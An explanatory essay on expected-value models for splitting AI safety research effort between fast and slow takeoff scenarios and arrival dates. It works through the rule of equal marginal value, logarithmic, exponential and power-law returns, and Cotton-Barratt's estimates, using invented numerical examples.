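# Expected-value models for splitting AI safety effort across takeoff scenarios

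## What are these models trying to decide?

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm, including a takeover in which humans permanently lose control. Researchers use the word "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond any human. They do not know whether it will last a few weeks or thirty years. A sudden takeoff and a gradual one would leave people with different problems and very different amounts of time, so some safety work that would help in one case would be close to useless in the other.

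Expected-value models are used to decide how a field with limited people and money should divide its work among takeoff scenarios before anyone knows which one will occur. The models are mostly short calculations. A modeller estimates how likely each scenario is, how much work other people will do in it, how quickly extra work stops helping and how much success would be worth, and then computes the division of effort with the best average result.

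The choice also affects individual projects. Buck Shlegeris (2022), in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work...*, argued that in a fast takeoff the danger never looks much more obvious than it does now. People who already worry about AI takeover will then do most of the research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, and their job is to solve it. In a slow takeoff, weaker systems will show many of the same faults first, and companies will work on them as part of their normal business. The useful job then is to predict which parts of the problem companies will neglect. One of his examples is debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge their answers. Shlegeris came to think that engineers would build the simple version anyway. A researcher who builds it today has therefore done something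 valuable if takeoff is fast and nobody else gets round to it, but has mostly saved a company some time if takeoff is slow.

Preparing legislation, by contrast, is mainly useful if takeoff is slow. Rose Hadshar and Alex Lintz note in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023) that regulation often responds to events, and that governments need time to draft, approve and carry it out. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly everything a human can. A bill written now, for legislators to take up once powerful AI has alarmed them, helps mainly if takeoff lasts long enough for them to act, and six weeks would be too short.

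### The terms

Takeoff is the period from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow takeoff lasts years to decades. Ajeya Cotra, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, illustrates the difference by supposing that AI automates all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in mid-2028. On the fast view, AI then improves itself to an unfathomably superhuman level within months, and within further months, weeks or days it creates technologies that would have taken humans centuries. On the slow view, AI cannot speed up its own progress that much until machines also take over the physical work behind it, such as making chips, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years.

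Some authors define takeoff differently. Tom Davidson, in a 2023 report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, measured it from when AI already has a huge impact but is still below human level to when it reaches human level. His takeoff ends about where the one defined above begins.

Timelines are a separate matter. A timeline is a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a stated milestone. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published one such forecast in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). The forecast explicitly covers only the time until AI can match or exceed human AI researchers, not the later progress to superintelligence.

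The scenarios in a model are the mutually exclusive cases among which it divides effort. They could be "fast takeoff" and "slow takeoff", or "arrival around 2027" and "arrival around 2035".

Suppose, as a made-up example, that fast takeoff has a probability of 25% and slow takeoff 75%. Effort is relevant safety work done before the problem must be solved, measured in researcher-years. Suppose the budget is 600 researcher-years, or a hundred people working for six years. Background effort is the work other people will do whatever the budget holder does. In this example, it is 100 researcher-years if takeoff is fast and 1,000 if it is slow. Neglectedness is how little background effort a scenario has, so fast takeoff is more neglected here. Tractability is how much progress a given increase in effort produces. Doubling the work on fast takeoff from 100 to 200 researcher-years might raise the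 chance of a good outcome there from 40% to 45%, while a doubling in a less tractable scenario might raise it by only one percentage point.

Expected value is an average weighted by probability. The five points in the example materialise only if takeoff is fast, so their expected value is 0.25 × 5, or 1.25 points. Marginal value is the expected gain from one more unit of effort. The hundred extra units in the example add 0.05 points each on average, so their marginal value is about 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125 points per researcher-year. Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill call the 0.05, which leaves out the probability, leverage in Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). Work could have unusually high leverage in a scenario that is still too improbable to deserve much effort.

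### An early argument for preparing for a fast takeoff

In August 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord published a short note for the Global Priorities Project, *Strategic considerations about different speeds of AI takeoff*. It uses almost no numbers, but it contains the core of most later models.

These models start from a problem called the near-sightedness of present safety work. Nobody knows exactly what form advanced AI will take, so specific work done today may not help with the problem that actually arrives. In a slow takeoff, researchers would have time to see the threat much more clearly and adjust their work to it, which might make that work several times more valuable.

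Their more important point was about the quantity of safety work. In a slow takeoff, concern about AI would probably spread through society, because people would see the danger as imminent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought that support might match or exceed support for work on climate change, and that the total amount of safety work might grow to hundreds of times what had been done before. They acknowledged that some research has to happen in sequence, so many people starting late cannot fully make up for years of steady work by a few. But they judged that the extra work would probably outweigh this, and added that a slower takeoff also leaves more time for sequential research.

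It follows that a fast takeoff would see far less safety work in total, and they concluded that an extra unit of work is likely to have a much larger marginal effect there. Safety research today should therefore generally focus on fast takeoff. They went as far as suggesting that people doing direct technical work might reasonably "condition on" a fast takeoff, meaning plan as though it were certain to happen. (They gave different advice to people choosing overall strategy, whom they urged to push for a slow takeoff wherever they could influence the matter.)

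The step from "less work in total" to "larger marginal effect" relies on an unstated assumption that returns diminish, so that each further unit of effort adds less to the chance of success than the one before. If instead the first thousand researcher-years achieved nothing and the next thousand achieved everything, a little extra work in the neglected scenario would be wasted. A reader raised much the same doubt under the copy that Cotton-Barratt and Ord posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. The reply was that such a curve calls for only a modest adjustment, since nobody has a robust argument about how hard the problem is and a planner should allow for a broad range of difficulties.

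Written out, the reasoning compares two products. One more unit of work should go to fast takeoff if

P(fast) × G(fast) > P(slow) × G(slow),

where P is the probability of a scenario and G is the gain from that unit if the scenario occurs. Dividing both sides gives the condition G(fast) / G(slow) > P(slow) / P(fast). At odds of three to one against a fast takeoff, as in the example, the unit has to do more than three times as much good there.

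Cotton-Barratt and Ord give a reason to think that the left-hand side, the ratio of the gain from an extra unit of effort under fast takeoff to the gain under slow takeoff, is large, but they give no figure for either side. The ratio depends heavily on how quickly returns diminish. A hundredfold difference in background effort is at the low end of what they had in mind. With that difference, if the gain from a unit falls in proportion to the work already in place, the ratio is 100, and fast takeoff is the better target unless slow takeoff is more than a hundred times as likely. If the gain falls only with the fifth root of the work in place, the ratio is about 2.5, and the extra unit should go to slow takeoff if that scenario is three times as likely as fast takeoff. Their note gives no reason to prefer either rate.

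The inequality also applies only to the next unit of effort. As a field moves people into fast-takeoff work, that work becomes less neglected and G(fast) falls. Planning the whole budget as though fast takeoff were certain therefore makes sense only if the inequality still holds for the last researcher-year.

A complete model needs a value for each of the following inputs.

| Input | What Cotton-Barratt and Ord provide | The made-up example |
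|---|---|---|
| Probability of each scenario | No figure | 25% fast, 75% slow |
| Background effort | Perhaps hundreds of times more in a slow takeoff | 100 units fast, 1,000 slow |
| Rate at which returns diminish | Implied, without a rate | Still to choose |
| Worth of success in each scenario | Some advantages of a world with many competing AI developers, without an overall verdict | Still to choose |
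| Transfer, the share of work aimed at one scenario that still helps if the other occurs | No figure, only the warning that early work may miss its target | Still to choose |

The example's tenfold gap in background effort is much smaller than the gap they imagined, so it tests their conclusion under less favourable conditions.

### Why most models use arrival dates instead

Later modellers have mostly kept this structure but changed the scenarios. They usually divide effort according to when AI reaches some milestone, and treat the length of takeoff as secondary. Taylor and MacAskill, for instance, compare worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

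Part of the appeal is probably practical. An arrival date affects several of the inputs because it fixes how many years the field has to recruit, raise money and learn. It also affects choices that people face. In Forethought's examples, outreach to high-school and college students and support for junior politicians, who need time to reach influential offices, both look much less valuable if the milestone comes in 2027 than if it comes in 2035 or 2045.

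Forecasts of arrival dates are also better developed than forecasts of takeoff speed. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes the literature on what happens after AI automates its own research as even less developed than the literature on timelines. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, trusts the model less on takeoff speeds than on arrival dates, and his trust in it on dates is limited.

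Using both dimensions at once multiplies the number of estimates needed. Convergence Analysis, a research group that applies scenario planning to AI, treats timelines and takeoff as separate parameters and defines a scenario as a combination of parameter values. Three dates and two speeds make six scenarios, each with its own probability, background effort and value of success to estimate. The group also discusses a case in which Kilian and colleagues listed 14 parameters, which combine into more than 15 million scenarios.

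Leaving takeoff speed out of a model does less harm if early arrival and fast takeoff tend to go together, and there are two main arguments that they do. The first concerns the order in which AI will take over the work of improving AI. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms and training methods, and the main delay is the roughly three months it takes to train a new leading model. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips, and factories then need many months to adopt the designs and produce a new stock of chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories, each of which takes years.

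Davidson and colleagues expect automation to proceed in the same order. Software work is entirely virtual, and AI companies can generate the training data for it from their own operations, while chip production requires advanced robotics. An early burst of self-improvement would therefore probably come from the software loop, which is the quickest. If that loop is too weak to keep accelerating by itself, which they think is about as likely as not, a burst would need the hardware loops and would come later and more slowly.

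The other argument is that timelines and takeoff speed have a common cause. Taylor and MacAskill point out that if each improvement in AI is difficult, expensive or time-consuming to find, human-level AI will take longer to arrive and progress beyond it will also be slower. Cotra makes a similar remark in a footnote to her scenarios.

In the AI Futures Project's simulations, 17% of all runs have a very steep takeoff, in which each doubling of the speed of AI research takes less than about 0.7 times as long as the one before. The share is 35% among runs in which AI becomes a superhuman programmer as early as 2027. Very steep takeoffs are therefore about twice as common when AI reaches that level early, though most of those early runs still don't have one. These figures are weaker evidence about the world than they look, because the forecasters built part of the link between early arrival and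 steep takeoff into the model by specifying that AI's coding ability and its skill at choosing experiments should tend to improve at related rates.

Kokotajlo himself is not sure that the link is real. Part of him expects takeoff to be extremely fast if AI arrives late, because so much computing power will have piled up by then and the first methods to cross the threshold will use it inefficiently, leaving a lot of room for quick gains. Hadshar and Lintz use this stockpile, which others call a compute overhang, as part of their case against Taylor and MacAskill's position. They argue that a slow takeoff is more likely if AI arrives early, while the overhang is small and a handful of companies, all of them Western when the two were writing in 2023, could still agree to go slowly. Neither fully accepted this argument, which they presented as the strongest version of a view held at OpenAI, whose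 chief executive, Sam Altman, had called early arrival with slow takeoff the safest combination.

The term "slow takeoff" is also confusing. Some authors use it for a smooth takeoff without sudden jumps, and Raemon, a writer on LessWrong, complained about this in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* (2024). He weakly expects smooth progress to reach powerful AI sooner, because each generation of AI helps build the next from early on. A "slow takeoff" in that sense might therefore go with short timelines.

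Even if most fast takeoffs come early, most early arrivals may still lead to slow takeoffs. Suppose, with invented figures, that early and late arrival are equally likely, and that takeoff is fast in 40% of early cases and 10% of late ones. The overall probability of a fast takeoff is then 25%, as in the example above, and four out of five fast takeoffs come early. But three out of five early arrivals lead to a slow takeoff. A field that followed a date-based model and put everyone on preparing for early arrival would, more often than not, face a slow takeoff, with companies and governments joining in the work along the way. It would also be unprepared for the late, fast takeoffs, which make up 5% of all cases.

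## How does a model turn scenario probabilities into a split of effort?

Comparing two products settles only where the next researcher-year should go. To divide a whole budget, a modeller has to estimate how the chance of success in each scenario changes with the total effort, and then look for the division that will

maximise the sum, over all scenarios, of p_i × v_i × S_i(b_i + x_i),

where the x_i cannot be negative and add up to the budget.

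The letter i stands for a scenario, such as fast takeoff. Its probability is p_i, and v_i is the value of success there, meaning how much better a good outcome would be than a bad one. S_i is the success function, the chance of a good outcome for any total amount of effort. That total consists of b_i, the background effort that other people will supply, and x_i, the effort that the planner assigns to the scenario. In the running example, the planner has 600 researcher-years to divide and wants to make

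0.25 × v_fast × S_fast(100 + x_fast) + 0.75 × v_slow × S_slow(1,000 + x_slow)

as large as possible.

A scenario's probability and the value of success in it affect the split only through their product, the scenario's weight. A 10% scenario in which success is worth three times as much has the same weight as a 30% scenario. For simplicity, suppose for now that success is worth the same in both kinds of takeoff, so the weights are just the probabilities, 0.25 and 0.75.

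The formula makes four simplifying assumptions. Adding b_i to x_i treats a researcher-year from the planner as interchangeable with one from anyone else. The formula also assumes that the planner's choices don't affect the probabilities, that work aimed at one scenario does nothing in the other (zero transfer), and that other people don't change what they do in response to the planner. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, made this last assumption in the first of his two models but added that he did not think it was accurate.

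Cotton-Barratt's scenarios were arrival dates for roughly human-level AI, either within 20 years of when he wrote or 20 to 70 years after. In Forethought's dated scenarios, leverage corresponds to v_i times the slope of S_i. The Global Priorities Project came closer to takeoff speed in the abstract of a planned model of marginal cost-effectiveness. It listed three things that determine the best safety work, including whether a better system would rapidly supersede the first human-level AI.

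### The rule of equal marginal value

Suppose a planner has put some effort into both takeoff scenarios. One more researcher-year would add 0.02 percentage points to the overall chance of success if it went to fast takeoff, and 0.01 points if it went to slow takeoff. Moving a researcher-year from slow to fast would therefore add a net 0.01 points. The planner can keep moving effort this way until the two marginal values are equal.

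At the best division, therefore, every scenario that receives effort has the same marginal value. A scenario that receives nothing must have a marginal value no higher than that even for its first researcher-year, since otherwise it would pay to move one there. In symbols, with S_i′ for the slope of the success function (the chance of success that one more researcher-year adds),

p_i × v_i × S_i′(b_i + x_i) = λ for every scenario with x_i above zero,

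p_i × v_i × S_i′(b_i) ≤ λ for every scenario with x_i equal to zero.

The shared marginal value, λ, is what one more researcher-year would be worth if the planner could add it to the budget, so it is useful for anyone deciding whether to recruit.

These conditions depend only on the slope of the success function. A scenario that will probably go well can therefore deserve as much effort as one that looks nearly hopeless, if an extra researcher-year changes the probability of success by the same amount in both.

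Funders apply the same rule to whole causes. *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen, 2024) describes how Open Philanthropy tries to equalise the marginal returns of its grantmaking. Open Philanthropy uses importance, neglectedness and tractability as proxies for cost-effectiveness where a direct estimate would be too difficult or error-prone.

Splitting effort so that its marginal value is equal across scenarios is best if each added unit of effort in a scenario achieves less than the one before. If a little effort achieves almost nothing and the gains come only with more, this split can be the worst one.

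### Why returns might be logarithmic

To get numbers out of the rule, a modeller has to choose a success function, but nobody knows how much work it would take to make advanced AI safe. In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt proposes a way to derive the function from that uncertainty. He supposes that a problem is completely solved once people have put in D units of resources, and that any smaller amount achieves nothing. Since nobody knows D, the chance of success after z units is the probability that D is at most z. The resulting curve is smooth because people are uncertain about D, even though the actual result would be all or nothing.

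He was interested in problems whose difficulty people cannot place even to an order of magnitude. His rough test is that there should be no amount X for which they would put more than 30% on D lying between X and 10X. A simple belief that passes the test gives every tenfold range the same probability. Cotton-Barratt admits that this is never exactly right, because a distribution that stayed flat for ever could not add up to 100%. The planner has to pick a lowest plausible difficulty L and a highest one H, and between them

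chance of success with z units = log(z / L) / log(H / L).

Suppose the difficulty of making a takeoff go well could lie anywhere between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years. The range contains four tenfold steps. If the difficulty is equally likely to fall in each step, each tenfold increase in effort adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success. The chance is 25% with 100 researcher-years, 50% with 1,000 and 75% with 10,000. Each doubling within the range adds about 7.5 points.

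Spreading the probability evenly over researcher-years rather than their logarithm implies a lot of knowledge about the problem, though it may look like the more neutral choice. With a range of 10 to 100,000, a planner who did this would be 90% sure that the problem needs more than 10,000 researcher-years and would see only a 1% chance that it needs fewer than 1,000.

With the logarithmic function, the gain from one more researcher-year is 1/(w × z), where w is the natural logarithm of H / L, here about 9.2, and z is total effort. The gain is 0.11 percentage points when total effort is 100 researcher-years, and a tenth as much when it is 1,000. It is inversely proportional to the work already done, which is one of the two possible rates of diminishing returns in Cotton-Barratt and Ord's argument about fast takeoff.

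The function fits badly when people know something about how difficult the problem is. In one of Cotton-Barratt's examples, a task has a mysterious part and a routine part that is known to take 1,000 units, so no amount below 1,000 can succeed. Safety work might look like that if every new system needed a long testing programme, regardless of what researchers had already discovered. In his opposite example, a problem has a slow but certain solution at 100,000 units, so much of the probability is concentrated at the top of the range.

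Past failure also changes the value of further work. If researchers would recognise a solution and have put in z units of effort without finding one, then D must be greater than z. The remaining probability falls into a shorter range, so an extra unit looks slightly more promising than before. This does not mean that a planner should assume the background effort in the running example will fail, because most of it lies in the future. If the same success function holds for both kinds of takeoff, past failure rules out the same low difficulties in both, so it raises the two marginal values by the same factor and does not affect the split.

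AI safety consists of many problems, though, rather than one with a single threshold. In a later post, Cotton-Barratt argued that such a field also tends to have logarithmic returns. He assumed that the problems' difficulties spread fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems are not systematically more or less valuable, and that no single discovery is far more valuable than the rest. Each tenfold range of difficulty then contains about as many problems, and about as much benefit, as the one before it, but solving all of its problems takes ten times as much effort.

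He checked this with a small simulation of a field with 100 equally valuable problems. The easiest takes one unit of work, and each of the others takes 5% more than the one before. With logarithmic returns, a unit of work should be a fifth as productive after 1,000 units as after 200. In the simulation, it is about a quarter as productive, close to the prediction, if researchers have no idea which problems are easy and work on all of them at once. The approximation is worse between 1,000 and 2,000 units, where productivity should halve but falls only by a factor of 1.4, because the field is running out of problems and each remaining one gets more attention. With 200 problems, productivity falls by a factor of 1.9. Cotton-Barratt suspected that this error was mostly an artefact, since real fields tend to open up new questions as they grow.

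The simulation adds up benefits problem by problem, so it assumes that solving each safety problem removes some of the risk. If overlooking any one problem could be fatal, solving half of them would be worth far less than half as much as solving them all, and the curve would at first get steeper instead of flatter.

Logarithmic returns also limit how far scenarios can differ in tractability. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* starts from a problem with a 10% chance of being solved for each doubling of resources. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, for the same 10%, and the essay argues that most solvable problems are easier than that. Cotton-Barratt reached a similar view in his 2015 report. If the difficulty of one risk could span six orders of magnitude and that of another only three,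 this would make their marginal values differ by a factor of two. He left the factor out of his simple model. Background effort can easily differ by a factor of ten or a hundred, so under logarithmic returns it will usually matter much more than tractability.

### The split in the running example

With the logarithmic function and difficulties between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years for both kinds of takeoff, the first researcher-year adds 0.25 / (9.2 × 100), or about 0.027 percentage points, if it goes to fast takeoff. If it goes to slow takeoff, it adds 0.75 / (9.2 × 1,000), or about 0.008 points. It is worth 3.3 times as much in the fast scenario because slow takeoff, though three times as likely, will have ten times as much background effort.

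The advantage shrinks as effort on fast takeoff builds up, and it disappears when

0.25 / (100 + x_fast) = 0.75 / 1,000,

which gives x_fast = 233. A planner with a budget of 233 researcher-years or less should put everything into fast takeoff, the less likely scenario. Beyond that point, keeping the marginal values equal means giving slow takeoff three researcher-years for every one that goes to fast takeoff. The remaining 367 therefore split into about 92 for fast takeoff and 275 for slow takeoff, and the whole budget of 600 splits into 325 and 275.

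Total effort is then 425 researcher-years if takeoff is fast and 1,275 if it is slow, which is exactly the ratio of the probabilities, one to three. This holds for logarithmic returns in general. Among the scenarios that receive any of the budget, total effort is proportional to weight, as long as difficulty spans the same number of orders of magnitude in each. With two scenarios that both receive something, and weights that add up to one, the planner's own contribution is

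x_i = weight_i × (budget + all background effort) − b_i.

For fast takeoff, the planner's allocation is 0.25 × 1,700 − 100 = 325. This is more than half of the budget for a scenario with a probability of one in four, because other people's work will be split one to ten between fast takeoff and the other scenario. The planner's allocation only brings the total to one to three.

With background effort alone, the overall chance of a good outcome is 43.8%. The best split of the 600 researcher-years raises it to 49.7%, compared with 49.0% if they all go to fast takeoff and 47.6% if they all go to slow takeoff. Choosing slow over fast takeoff therefore lowers the chance by 1.4 percentage points, while putting everything into fast takeoff instead of using the best split lowers it by 0.7.

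### Returns that diminish at other rates

At the end of the appendix to his 2015 report, Cotton-Barratt warns that his models' results depend quite a bit on the assumption of logarithmic returns. In the running example, other success functions give quite different splits.

| Returns | Gain from one more unit when total effort is z | Rule for total effort | Split of the 600 (fast / slow) |
|---|---|---|---|
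| Linear | k, whatever z is | All new effort goes to the scenario with the largest weight × k | 0 / 600 |
| Exponential, with k = 1/1,000 | k × e^(−kz) | Funded scenarios differ by a fixed number of units | 201 / 399 |
| Logarithmic | 1 / (w × z) | Proportional to weight | 325 / 275 |
| Power law, with η = 0.5 | proportional to z^(−η) | Proportional to weight^(1/η) | 70 / 530 |

With linear returns, each researcher-year adds the same amount however many came before it. Moving effort between scenarios doesn't change their marginal values, so if those values differ, the planner puts everything into the scenario with the higher one. If k is the same in both, that scenario is slow takeoff, because it is more likely. Background effort makes no difference. A planner faces linear returns if they believe the problem is equally likely to take any number of researcher-years within some range, at least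 until total effort reaches the top of that range.

The exponential case comes from the Second World War, when Bernard Koopman worked out how the US Navy's Antisubmarine Warfare Operations Research Group should divide its search for submarines among different areas. The Navy circulated the results in a confidential report, and Koopman later published a reworked account in *The Theory of Search* (1957). His problem has almost the same form as the takeoff problem. A submarine is in one of several areas with known probabilities, and effort spent in the wrong area finds nothing.

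*A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory* (Engler, 1970) sets out the derivation. A ship searches an area A along a path of length L and can detect a submarine within a strip of width W. Navigation errors make even a careful search somewhat random, so Koopman treated the path as N short pieces laid down at random. Each piece has roughly a WL / (NA) chance of finding a submarine that is in the area. The pieces succeed or fail independently, so for large N the chance that they all miss is e^(−WL/A), and the chance of detection is 1 − e^(−WL/A). Returns diminish because the ship keeps crossing water it has already searched, and the chance of detection never quite reaches one.

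Koopman found that a searcher with two areas should sometimes ignore one of them. The choice depends on each area's density, which is its probability divided by its size. If area 2 would still have a higher density than area 1 after the whole search had been spent there, the searcher should search only area 2. Otherwise, the searcher should divide the search between them. Engler extends this to any number of areas, each with a threshold below which it should get nothing. This is the same condition as for unfunded scenarios, with λ as the threshold.

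With an exponential success function, each researcher-year has the same small chance of solving the problem if nobody has solved it yet. Suppose that chance is one in a thousand, so that k = 1/1,000 in both kinds of takeoff. Marginal values are then equal when total effort in slow takeoff exceeds total effort in fast takeoff by ln(3) / k, about 1,099 researcher-years. Background effort already puts slow takeoff 900 ahead, so the planner gives it the first 199 researcher-years of the budget and divides the other 401 equally between the two.

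If the problem is easier, with a chance of one in 500 per researcher-year, the required lead shrinks to 549. Background effort already provides a larger lead than that, so fast takeoff gets the first 351 units and ends up with 475 of the 600. The planner therefore has to know how hard the problem is before dividing the budget under exponential returns, whereas under logarithmic returns the difficulty estimate can be off by a factor of ten in both scenarios without changing the split, as long as total effort stays within the plausible range.

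*Search Theory* (Richardson, 1986) describes a method that also works for a long list of scenarios. The searcher guesses λ, then adds effort to each place separately until its marginal value falls to λ. If the total is less than the budget, the guess was too high and the searcher tries a lower one. In the running example with logarithmic returns, a guess of 0.01 percentage points per researcher-year gives 171 units to fast takeoff and none to slow. A guess of 0.005 gives effort to both but uses about 1,070 units, which exceeds the budget of 600. The total matches the budget when λ is about 0.0064.

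Richardson also reports that if returns diminish throughout, a searcher who makes the best use of each successive batch of effort also makes the best use of the total, which makes it easier to plan in stages. When the target's position follows a bell-shaped distribution, the best plan is to search a disk around the most likely point and widen it as more effort becomes available. A planner for AI safety could likewise spend the first 233 researcher-years on fast takeoff without knowing whether more money would come, and would not need to reassign any of that effort if it did. Searchers have used the theory to look for a hydrogen bomb lost off Spain in 1966 and for the sunken submarine *Scorpion* in 1968.

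The exponential function is less convincing outside the military. *Optimum Distribution of Effort* (de Guenin, 1961) extended Koopman's solution to other functions, and Engler mentions mining and oil exploration as fields where the exponential function does not hold. The exponential function also fits research poorly, because nobody knows k. Richardson and Belkin studied searches in which k is uncertain because nobody is sure how good the sensors are. Averaging over the possible values of k gives a curve on which returns fall more slowly at high levels of effort, because extra effort at those levels is most useful when k turns out to be small. For some common distributions of k, the gain from an extra unit of effort eventually falls as a power of total effort.

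In a power law, the gain from one more unit of effort is proportional to z^(−η), where η (eta) measures how fast returns diminish. Doubling the total effort z divides the gain by 2^η. Setting p_i × v_i × z_i^(−η) equal to λ for every funded scenario gives a total effort z_i proportional to weight^(1/η). At η = 1, returns are logarithmic and total effort is proportional to weight. When η is below 1, differences in total effort are proportionally larger than differences in probability. At η = 0.5, for example, a scenario three times as likely should end up with nine times the total effort, as in the table. Returns become linear as η approaches zero. When η is above 1, differences in total effort are proportionally smaller than differences in probability, and for very large η the planner aims for equal total effort across scenarios, whatever their probabilities.

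Engineers use the same formula to share capacity among the users of a network. *Lower Bounds for the Fair Resource Allocation Problem (2018)* calls it weighted α-fairness, with α in place of η. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Energy Resource Allocations (2024)* applies it to energy and notes that the allocation produces the largest total benefit at α = 0, while as α goes to infinity it does as much as possible for whoever is worst off.

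One way to estimate η for research is to start from beliefs about how difficult a problem is. Cotton-Barratt suggested a Pareto distribution for people who know essentially nothing about the problem. This distribution has no upper limit on difficulty, and a parameter α determines how thick its long tail is. After z units of work without success, the next unit has an α/z chance of solving the problem, which resembles the logarithmic case. But a planner dividing future effort also has to allow for the chance that earlier units will have already solved it. The expected gain from each unit then falls as z^(−(1+α)), so η is 1 + α, and returns diminish somewhat faster than logarithmically.

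The other way starts from the available opportunities. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, assumes that a funder with many possible projects takes the most cost-effective first. If the amount the funder can spend at or above a given level of cost-effectiveness follows a power law with exponent α, then η = 1/α. With α = 2, for example, the funder must spend four times as much before the best remaining project is half as good, so η is 0.5. The post reports that Open Philanthropy used an η of 0.375 in 2021 to model giving through GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and that it tends to treat returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default. Neither is an estimate for AI safety research.

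A reader of the post pointed out that if η is 1 or more, the first unit spent on something nobody has worked on has infinite value. The problem doesn't arise in the running example because both takeoff scenarios have some background effort. But a planner who added a scenario that nobody else was working on would always have to fund it, however improbable it was. The logarithmic function avoids this only because it starts at 10 researcher-years, below which effort achieves nothing.

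In a discussion with the post's author, Cotton-Barratt was still drawn to the log-uniform model for the difficulty of finding important research breakthroughs. He thought something like the Pareto model might suit opportunities to fund research, because a funder who advertises can always find plenty of mediocre research to pay for. If he is right, a foundation funding work on fast takeoff and a researcher choosing what to study could reasonably use different values of η for the same scenario.

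## How much more does work count where few others will be working?

Cotton-Barratt's 2015 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford, contained the first explicit model with estimates. He compared a little extra safety work aimed at AI that arrives by about 2035 with the same amount aimed at AI that arrives in the following five decades. He left out later arrivals because work done in 2015 would probably matter less in those cases. The same arithmetic applies to comparing a fast takeoff with a slow one.

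Cotton-Barratt put the boundary between the soon and later scenarios at 20 years because he thought the best strategies change around then. If AI comes later, recruiting is attractive because new people have time to train and do their own work. If it comes soon, researchers have to work on the technical problems directly, perhaps assuming a particular kind of AI so that they solve at least some cases. When a reader of his online announcement, *Report—Allocating risk mitigation across time*, asked what work for the soon scenario would look like, he suggested studying the most plausible designs for advanced AI, finding ways to contain a dangerous system, and collecting good data on human values in case AI can learn them easily. He added that all three might turn out to be useless.

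### If other people's work is fixed

In the simpler of his two models, which can be called the direct model, extra work today has no effect on how much other people do. The value of a unit of work is the probability of the scenario multiplied by the gain there, which under logarithmic returns is inversely proportional to r, the total work that everyone will have done by the time AI arrives. The gain is also proportional to n, the relevance of work done today, which allows for near-sightedness. If a researcher-year now is worth only a fifth of one done on the eve of AI's arrival, n is 0.2. The comparison between the scenarios is therefore a product of three ratios:

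value of soon work / value of later work = p(soon)/p(later) × n(soon)/n(later) × r(later)/r(soon).

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at the institute. Eight of them estimated the probability ratio after a discussion. He had five estimates for each of the other ratios, made without discussion. The table also includes h, the work already done by 2015, which he uses in his other model.

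| Ratio | What it compares | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| p(soon) / p(later) | Probability of each scenario | 0.22 |
| n(soon) / n(later) | Relevance of a unit of today's work | 1.5 |
| r(later) / r(soon) | Total work by the time AI arrives | 10 |
| h(later) / h(soon) | Work done so far | 3 |

Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work on the soon scenario is worth about three times as much, even though that scenario is much less likely.

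A probability ratio of 0.22 means that AI is about 4.5 times as likely to arrive later as soon. Today's work is more relevant to AI that comes soon, which reduces the disadvantage of working on early arrival to a factor of three. Work on early arrival is therefore worth more if the later problem will receive more than about three times as much work in total, and the median guess was ten times. These are all guesses about quantities that nobody could observe in 2015, and individual answers differed enough that replacing one person's with another's might reverse the result.

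Early researchers don't gain a further advantage from getting the easiest problems. An extra researcher-year in 2015 solves an easier problem than one in 2034, but later researchers then have to start on harder ones, so the net gain is one more problem solved at the hard end of the list. This is why the direct model uses the total work done by the deadline instead of the work done so far.

Cotton-Barratt also pointed out that a planner who is unsure how much work others will do should average 1/r, because the gain depends on 1/r. This makes a crowded scenario more attractive than its average level of effort would suggest. Suppose the planner in the running example thinks slow takeoff is equally likely to bring 100 or 1,900 researcher-years of background effort, which still averages 1,000. The first extra researcher-year would achieve ten times as much at 100 as at 1,000, and about half as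 much at 1,900. Its expected gain is therefore 5.3 times what it would be if background effort were certain to be 1,000, and the same as if it were certain to be 190. The first researcher-year should then go to slow takeoff, where it is worth 1.6 times as much as in fast takeoff. With a certain 1,000, it was worth 3.3 times as much in fast takeoff. The chance that companies and governments fail to respond to a slow takeoff can therefore matter more than the best estimate of their response.

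### If work attracts more work

Cotton-Barratt doubted that other people's work is fixed, and his growth model goes to the opposite extreme. In it, the total work on each problem grows exponentially until AI arrives, driven by the work and attention the problem has already received. Raising the total by 1% now therefore raises it by 1% at every later date.

With logarithmic returns, a 1% increase in total effort adds the same amount to the chance of success whether the total is 100 or 100,000. It no longer matters when AI arrives or how large the field has become by then. All that matters is how big a share of the existing work the new unit represents, and the comparison becomes

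value of soon work / value of later work = p(soon)/p(later) × h(later)/h(soon).

The median estimates give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the later scenario is now worth about one and a half times as much as work on the soon scenario.

Some invented totals that match the medians show why the answer reverses. Suppose people have done 10 researcher-years of work on the soon problem and 30 on the later one, and these totals will reach 100 and 1,000 by the time AI arrives.

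| | Soon | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Work done so far | 10 | 30 |
| Total when AI arrives | 100 | 1,000 |
| Gain in that total from one extra researcher-year, direct model | 1.5% (1% × relevance of 1.5) | 0.1% |
| Gain in that total from one extra researcher-year, growth model | 10% | 3.3% |
| Relative probability | 0.22 | 1 |
| Value, direct model | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Value, growth model | 2.2 | 3.3 |

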